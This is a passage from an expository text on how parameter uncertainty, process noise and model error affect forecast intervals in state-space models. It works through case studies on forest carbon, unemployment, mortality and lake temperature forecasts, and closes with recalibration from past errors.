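For the cumulative total, process noise falls from the largest source of uncertainty to a minor one because, as in the drift example, shocks largely cancel over time while a parameter error accumulates. If the shocks in the 768 half-hours were independent with variance 1, their sum would have a variance of 768. A constant error with a variance of only 0.01 would add $768^2 \times 0.01$, or about 5,900, to the variance of the total. Shocks in the fitted model last for several half-hours, so they cancel more slowly, but parameters still account for most of the uncertainty in the total. Errors in the weather inputs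 can last for days, which helps to explain why their share also rises.

Better parameter estimates would therefore only slightly improve a forecast for one half-hour but would greatly improve a forecast of the forest's total carbon uptake. The shares depend on which of these is being forecast, so neither set applies to the model in general.

All these shares are for the true exchange, so they leave out the observation noise that a forecast of the tower's readings would include. The data constrain the variance of this noise only weakly. The posterior for its precision, the reciprocal of the variance, has a mean of 7.3 and a 95 per cent interval from 1.0 to 26.5, which corresponds to a variance between about 0.04 and 1.04. The process-noise variance is about 12, so even the top of this range would add only about 8 per cent to the variance of a forecast one half-hour ahead.

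That small addition may be misleading. Dietze notes that the result is somewhat at odds with other research on such towers, which finds substantial measurement error. Some of the estimated process noise may be measurement error, since the two can be hard to separate in a series. If so, the 73 per cent is too high.

### Fifty years of forest growth

Raiho, Dietze and colleagues (2020), in *Towards understanding predictability in ecology*, divided the variance of a much longer forecast by source. They used a forest gap model, which simulates how individual trees sprout, grow and die as they compete for light, water and nutrients. They ran it for a plot at Harvard Forest in Massachusetts from 1960 to 2010 and compared the simulated weight of living wood with estimates from tree rings and surveys.

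Gap models already include one form of process noise, since births and deaths are partly random. Raiho and colleagues also estimated how far the model's yearly predictions drifted from the true state for other reasons, after allowing for error in the tree-ring data. In their summary, this remaining process noise accounts for 49.1 per cent of the forecast variance, weather for 32.5 per cent, parameters for 18.3 per cent, and random births and deaths for only 0.09 per cent. They found 15 earlier forecasting studies that used gap models. All 15 included random births and deaths, but only one included any other source of uncertainty.

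The ranking depends heavily on the forecast's starting state. In one set of runs, the researchers started from a forest that the model had grown to equilibrium. In the other, they corrected the starting state with the tree-ring data for 1960. The table shows the average forecast variance as they added each source of uncertainty, with shares calculated from these averages.

| Sources included so far | Variance, equilibrium start | Share of latest source | Variance, start from data | Share of latest source |
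|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random births and deaths, initial state | 0.1 | under 0.1% | 1.5 | 2% |
| + parameters | 141 | 43% | 20.3 | 27% |
| + weather | 310 | 52% | 30.1 | 14% |
| + remaining process noise | 326 | 5% | 71 | 58% |

Process noise contributes 5 per cent in one case and 58 per cent in the other. The shares in the summary match neither column, possibly because they average the yearly shares instead of the yearly variances. The most reliable result is that the starting data cut the average variance from 326 to 71. The initial state can therefore matter for decades in a slowly changing system, whereas its effect disappeared within hours in the carbon model.

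Raiho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run every combination of sources, so their division of the variance is incomplete. They added process noise last, so its share includes all of its interactions with the parameters and the weather. They also fixed the size of the process noise at its posterior mean, which leaves out the uncertainty about that size.

Comparison with the tree-ring data suggests that the forecast variance was too small when the forecast started from data and included only random births and deaths, and perhaps too large when it included every source of uncertainty. In the first case, the forecast standard deviation was about 1.2 kilograms of carbon per square metre, but the typical error was 4.4. In the second, the standard deviation was about 8.4 and the typical error 2.0. Data from one plot can't settle whether 8.4 is too large, because a forecast that is too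 high in one year tends to stay too high for many years. Even if 8.4 were correct, an error of 2.0 or less would occur about one time in five.

### The natural rate of unemployment

In economics, the hidden state is often the quantity policymakers care about. One example is the natural rate of unemployment, the rate at which inflation neither rises nor falls. The economy is probably in recession if actual unemployment is clearly above the natural rate, and probably expanding if it is clearly below.

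Rodriguez and Ruiz re-examined a state-space model by Doménech and Gómez that estimates the natural rate of unemployment from US output, inflation, unemployment and investment. The model has more than 20 parameters, and the data are 221 quarterly observations from 1948 to early 2003. Unemployment fell outside the 90 per cent plug-in intervals for the natural rate in the late 1960s, indicating an expansion, and in the early 1980s, indicating a recession. Doménech and Gómez had concluded that the gap between unemployment and its natural rate identifies expansions and recessions very accurately.

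When Rodriguez and Ruiz allowed for parameter uncertainty with their own bootstrap, the interval for the natural rate became so wide that unemployment stayed inside it throughout the period. This supports earlier doubts by Staiger and colleagues about whether the gap between unemployment and the natural rate is useful for policy. Allowing for parameter uncertainty left the estimate of the natural rate unchanged but reduced confidence that unemployment differed from it.

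Some corrections widen the intervals more than others. The table shows how much the average standard error rises above the plug-in value for the model's four hidden quantities. Rodriguez and Ruiz label the underlying figures mean squared errors, but their sizes make sense only as standard errors. For example, the plug-in figure for the natural rate is 0.0050, or half a percentage point of unemployment. If it were a mean squared error, the 90 per cent interval would extend almost 12 points on either side.

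| Hidden quantity | Hamilton's draws | Pfeffermann and Tiller's bootstrap | Rodriguez and Ruiz, normal noise | Rodriguez and Ruiz, reshuffled errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output gap | +50% | +52% | +66% | +98% |
| Natural rate of unemployment | +2% | +2% | +26% | +78% |
| Long-run investment rate | +5% | +58% | +259% | +278% |
| Core inflation | +2% | +4% | +31% | +26% |

Parameter uncertainty in the output gap, the difference between actual output and the economy's potential, is substantial under every method. For the natural rate, it is almost zero under two of the four methods, and the wide band that Rodriguez and Ruiz plot comes from the method that gives the largest increase in uncertainty. That method may be the most suitable, because it does not assume normal noise and the forecast errors for unemployment looked asymmetric. Nobody observes the natural rate, so later data cannot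 show which interval was right. The application weakens the case for using the natural rate as a recession signal but does not prove that the signal is useless.

### A wide interval with fixed parameters

A wide interval does not mean that the forecaster has allowed for parameter uncertainty. Li, Zhou and Pitt (2026), in *Dynamic Mortality Forecasting via Mixed-Frequency State-Space Models*, forecast US death rates for ages 20 to 90. Their model extends a standard one by Lee and Carter, in which the death rate $m_{x,t}$ at age $x$ in year $t$ satisfies

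$$\log m_{x,t} = a_x + b_x k_t + \varepsilon_{x,t}$$

The index $k_t$ is a hidden state that all ages share. The constants $a_x$ and $b_x$ give each age's average level and its sensitivity to the index. Li and colleagues let the index change every month and estimated it from both monthly death counts and annual death rates. They set the annual index equal to the average of the twelve monthly values.

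They compared this joint model with a staged method, which first estimates a monthly index and then treats the estimates as exact data when fitting the equation for how the index moves. The staged method then combines its forecasts with those of a separate annual model so that the monthly deaths add up to the annual total. Both methods produce plug-in forecasts, because they keep the parameters fixed at their estimates when simulating the future.

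The joint model nevertheless gave much wider 95 per cent intervals for 2015 to 2019 at ages 60 and 70 and at most other ages. Its estimated process-noise variance for the monthly index was 5.56, compared with 1.45 in the separate monthly model, while the observation-noise variances were similar. The standard deviation of each shock was therefore almost twice as large, and the effect grows with the forecast horizon. Combining the monthly and annual forecasts also narrowed the rival method's intervals.

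Li and colleagues think the joint model attributes more of the variation to the index because it has to fit both sets of data at once, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately. They call the joint model's wider intervals more cautious and warn that the narrower ones may understate uncertainty. They do not report how often either set contained the actual death rates, so the wider intervals could also be too wide. Five test years would be a weak check anyway, because a single index drives the forecasts for every age and errors at different ages tend to occur together.

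### Scored forecasts for seven lakes

The National Ecological Observatory Network runs a forecasting challenge in which teams predict its measurements before it collects them. *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?* (Olsson, Carey and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 100,475 forecasts that teams submitted in 2023 for water temperature and dissolved oxygen in seven US lakes. Each forecast covered the next 1 to 30 days and had to include a measure of uncertainty.

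They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(y) - H(y - y_{\text{obs}})\right)^2 dy$$

$F(y)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $y$, and $H$ is 0 for $y$ below the actual outcome $y_{\text{obs}}$ and 1 otherwise. The score is lower when the forecast puts more probability close to the outcome, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error. The baseline forecast was a normal distribution centered on the average temperature for the same day in earlier years, with its spread based on past variation.

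Only 10 of the 29 other water-temperature models beat the baseline over the whole 30 days, and the best of them beat it by 0.22°C on average. Olsson and colleagues recorded whether each model included uncertainty from weather inputs, parameters, process noise, the initial state and observation noise.

| Sources included | Beat the baseline | Did not beat it |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 6 | 2 |
| Fewer than five | 4 | 17 |

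The eight models in the top row differ from the others in more than their treatment of uncertainty, so their results are weaker support for including every source than they appear. Most of them simulate the physics of heat in a lake, and several are versions of one another, with and without a procedure that corrects the state as new data arrive. Two of the six successful models are averages that include these physical models. The successful models may have done better because they predicted the temperature well, and their developers may also have been more thorough about uncertainty.

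The score is also more sensitive to the centre of a forecast than to its width. If the errors are normal and the forecast has the right centre, an interval that is a third too wide worsens the expected score by only about 2.5 per cent, and one that is a quarter too narrow has a similar effect. A good rank in the challenge is therefore weak evidence that a model's uncertainty estimates are right.

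Coverage is a more direct test of interval width, and most of the ten successful models had 80 per cent intervals that were too wide. The intervals from the two multi-model averages contained the most outcomes, 91.5 and 96.2 per cent. If the errors were normal, these intervals were roughly 34 and 62 per cent too wide. Pooling tends to cause this when the individual forecasts are already wide, because the pooled variance is their average variance plus the variance between their means. XGBoost, a machine-learning model that here included only weather and process uncertainty, had the coverage closest to 80 per cent, at 80.4 per cent.

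Half of the models that failed to beat the baseline had 80 per cent intervals that were too narrow. Across all the models, overconfidence was also more common at 95 per cent than at 80 per cent, which suggests that large errors happened more often than the forecast distributions implied. A model's intervals can therefore be too narrow on unusual days even if they are wider than necessary on ordinary ones.

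Two other machine-learning models come closer to showing the effect of leaving out sources of uncertainty. Both included only uncertainty in the weather, which is small for the next few days. Their intervals were too narrow at first, and their scores relative to the baseline improved over the first week or so as the weather forecasts spread out. Olsson and colleagues take this as a sign that the models needed other sources of uncertainty at short range. But the models' average bias also fell over those days, so the wider intervals may explain only part of the improvement.

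These forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because those issued on consecutive days cover mostly the same future days and all the models were tested on the same seven lakes under the same weather. Two lakes in North Dakota were unusually warm in 2023, so the baseline performed poorly there and the other models looked good by comparison.

### Testing plug-in and Bayesian forecasts on real data

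Isolating the value of averaging over the parameters requires plug-in and Bayesian forecasts from the same state-space model, scored against the same outcomes. None of the applications above does this in full, but the forest study comes closest. When the initial state came from data, adding parameter uncertainty cut the typical error from 4.4 to 2.4 kilograms of carbon per square metre. However, neither set of forecasts included weather uncertainty or the remaining process noise, and the study does not report coverage.

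The improvement in the point forecast is also specific to nonlinear models. In the gap model, averaging over parameter values changes the mean forecast because some values let species that would otherwise die out survive. In the drift example with a uniform prior, the plug-in and Bayesian forecasts have the same centre and differ only in width.

A fair comparison needs a lot of data. In the simulations of the local level model with 50 observations, plug-in intervals covered about 92 per cent of outcomes instead of the nominal 95. A shortfall of that size would reach 1.96 standard errors only with about 200 independent outcomes. Showing that a correction helps is harder, because the bootstrap intervals in those simulations covered only about eight more outcomes per thousand. An agency with one annual survey will never have enough data for such a test.

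The difference in coverage between plug-in and corrected intervals should be much easier to detect in collections of short series whose models have many parameters. In the simulations with 16 quarters of seasonal data, it was roughly 20 percentage points, which a few dozen independent series could reveal. Long series from a simple model are poorly suited to detecting a benefit from the correction, and a null result there would be little evidence about short series.

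### Wrong models and changing conditions

Like Chatfield, Hyndman thinks parameter uncertainty is only part of the problem. His post on R-bloggers lists four sources of forecast uncertainty: the random errors, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process that produced the past data will continue. Intervals from time-series software generally allow only for the random errors. Hyndman cites a 2002 study of exponential smoothing in which the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained only 71 to 87 per cent of the outcomes in data held back from the estimation.

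If the errors were normal and centred on zero, those intervals would have to be 29 to 85 per cent wider to reach 95 per cent coverage. In the simulations of the local level model with 50 observations, plug-in intervals were only 2 to 3 per cent narrower than intervals with known parameters. Model error could well explain much of the difference, but the short seasonal series in the previous section lost a comparable amount of coverage even though the fitted model had the right form. The 2002 figures combine all the missing sources, so they do not show how much each one contributed.

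The drift example shows how the two omissions interact. The agency estimates the herd's drift from 40 years of exact counts and forecasts ten years ahead. Suppose a new disease arrives just after the forecast and lowers the true drift by 0.5 a year. The ten-year forecast is then too high by 5 on average.

| Coverage of 95% interval, ten years ahead | Plug-in | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Drift unchanged | 92.0% | 95.0% |
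| Drift falls by 0.5 a year | 63.2% | 70.7% |

The disease reduces coverage far more than ignoring parameter uncertainty does, as Chatfield and Hyndman would expect. Averaging over the drift can't correct for the disease, because the posterior describes the drift of the past 40 years. A longer record would reduce coverage slightly further by narrowing the Bayesian interval. Still, the Bayesian interval's coverage is 7.5 percentage points higher than the plug-in interval's after the change and 3 points higher without it. Parameter uncertainty and model error are separate problems, so the presence of model error is no reason to ignore parameter uncertainty.

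A model can allow for some changes. If the drift follows its own random walk, for example, the forecast includes gradual changes like those in the record, but the variance of those changes becomes another parameter that the data may barely identify. The forecaster has to account for a disease with no precedent in the data through a prior or a separate scenario.

Using several models is another common response. Guan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Ecosystem Modeling*, explain its limits by splitting the error of an average forecast into bias, errors that the models share and errors that are specific to each. For $k$ models with the same error variance $\sigma^2$, a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors of any two, and an average bias of $b$, the mean squared error is

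$$b^2 + \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{k}$$

Adding models reduces only the last term. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and there is no bias, ten models reduce the mean squared error from $\sigma^2$ to $0.55\sigma^2$, and adding more cannot reduce it below $0.5\sigma^2$. The physical lake models in the forecasting challenge used the same weather forecasts and many of the same equations, so they probably shared many errors.

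Guan and colleagues also point out that a model that omits or misrepresents an important process can have a bias that calibration does not remove. Averaging models helps if their biases have opposite signs, but not if they all omit the same process. The models can then agree closely because they share the omission, which makes the forecast interval too narrow. A Bayesian average has the same limitation, since it assigns probability only to the models the forecaster has included.

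### Recalibration on past errors

A forecaster can also correct the width of the intervals without knowing why they are wrong. The simplest method is to take past forecasts for the same horizon and divide each absolute error by the model's standard deviation for that forecast. If 95 per cent of these ratios are below 2.6, for example, the new 95 per cent interval extends 2.6 of the model's standard deviations on either side of the forecast instead of 1.96.

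The errors used for recalibration must come from forecasts of data the model had not yet seen, because a fitted model follows its own sample too closely. Recalibration can then correct a consistent error in interval width, whether it comes from ignored parameter uncertainty, too little process noise or a poor choice of model. It can also narrow intervals that are too wide; for example, the lake forecasts' 80 per cent intervals, which covered 96.2 per cent of outcomes, could have been more than a third narrower if the errors were normal and the next year resembled 2023. If past errors have a stable average, the forecaster can also correct new forecasts for it.

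Recalibration needs enough past forecasts. If there are 19 past ratios and the next is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, an interval based on the largest past ratio has exactly 95 per cent coverage on average. But about one time in twenty, the largest past ratio will be so small that the true coverage of new forecasts is about 85 per cent or less. Estimating the correction from past errors therefore adds parameter uncertainty, which is why Siegert and colleagues widened their recalibrated forecasts.

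Data are especially scarce at long horizons. If the agency fits the model to the first ten of its 40 years, the rest contain only three separate ten-year periods. It could issue a ten-year forecast every year, but the periods would overlap and their errors would be strongly correlated. The factor that corrects the one-year intervals would not correct the ten-year ones, because the effect of an error in the drift grows with the horizon. The agency has too few past errors to estimate how much wider the ten-year intervals should be, but a model that allows for parameter uncertainty can supply some of that widening.

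A single correction factor also corrects only the average coverage. In the earlier example with a true $q$ of 0.25, intervals for the next count had 89.7 per cent coverage for herds with an estimated $q$ of 0.05, and 96.6 per cent for those with an estimate of 0.45. An agency that pooled the errors from many such herds would find coverage of about 93 per cent and widen every interval slightly. The first group's intervals would still be too narrow, and the second group's, already wider than necessary, would become wider.

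Past errors also cannot be used to detect a change that has not happened yet. In the disease example, even an unlimited record of ten-year forecast errors under the old drift would have widened the plug-in interval by only the missing 12 per cent. After the disease arrived, the widened interval would have covered 71 per cent of outcomes, the same as the Bayesian interval.

Intervals for a hidden state, such as the herd's true size or the natural rate of unemployment, cannot be recalibrated against outcomes, because nobody observes the state. Correcting the intervals for next year's count does not ensure that those for the herd's true size are right. A model that treats counting errors as real changes in herd size can forecast the counts well and still give intervals for the true size that are far too wide.
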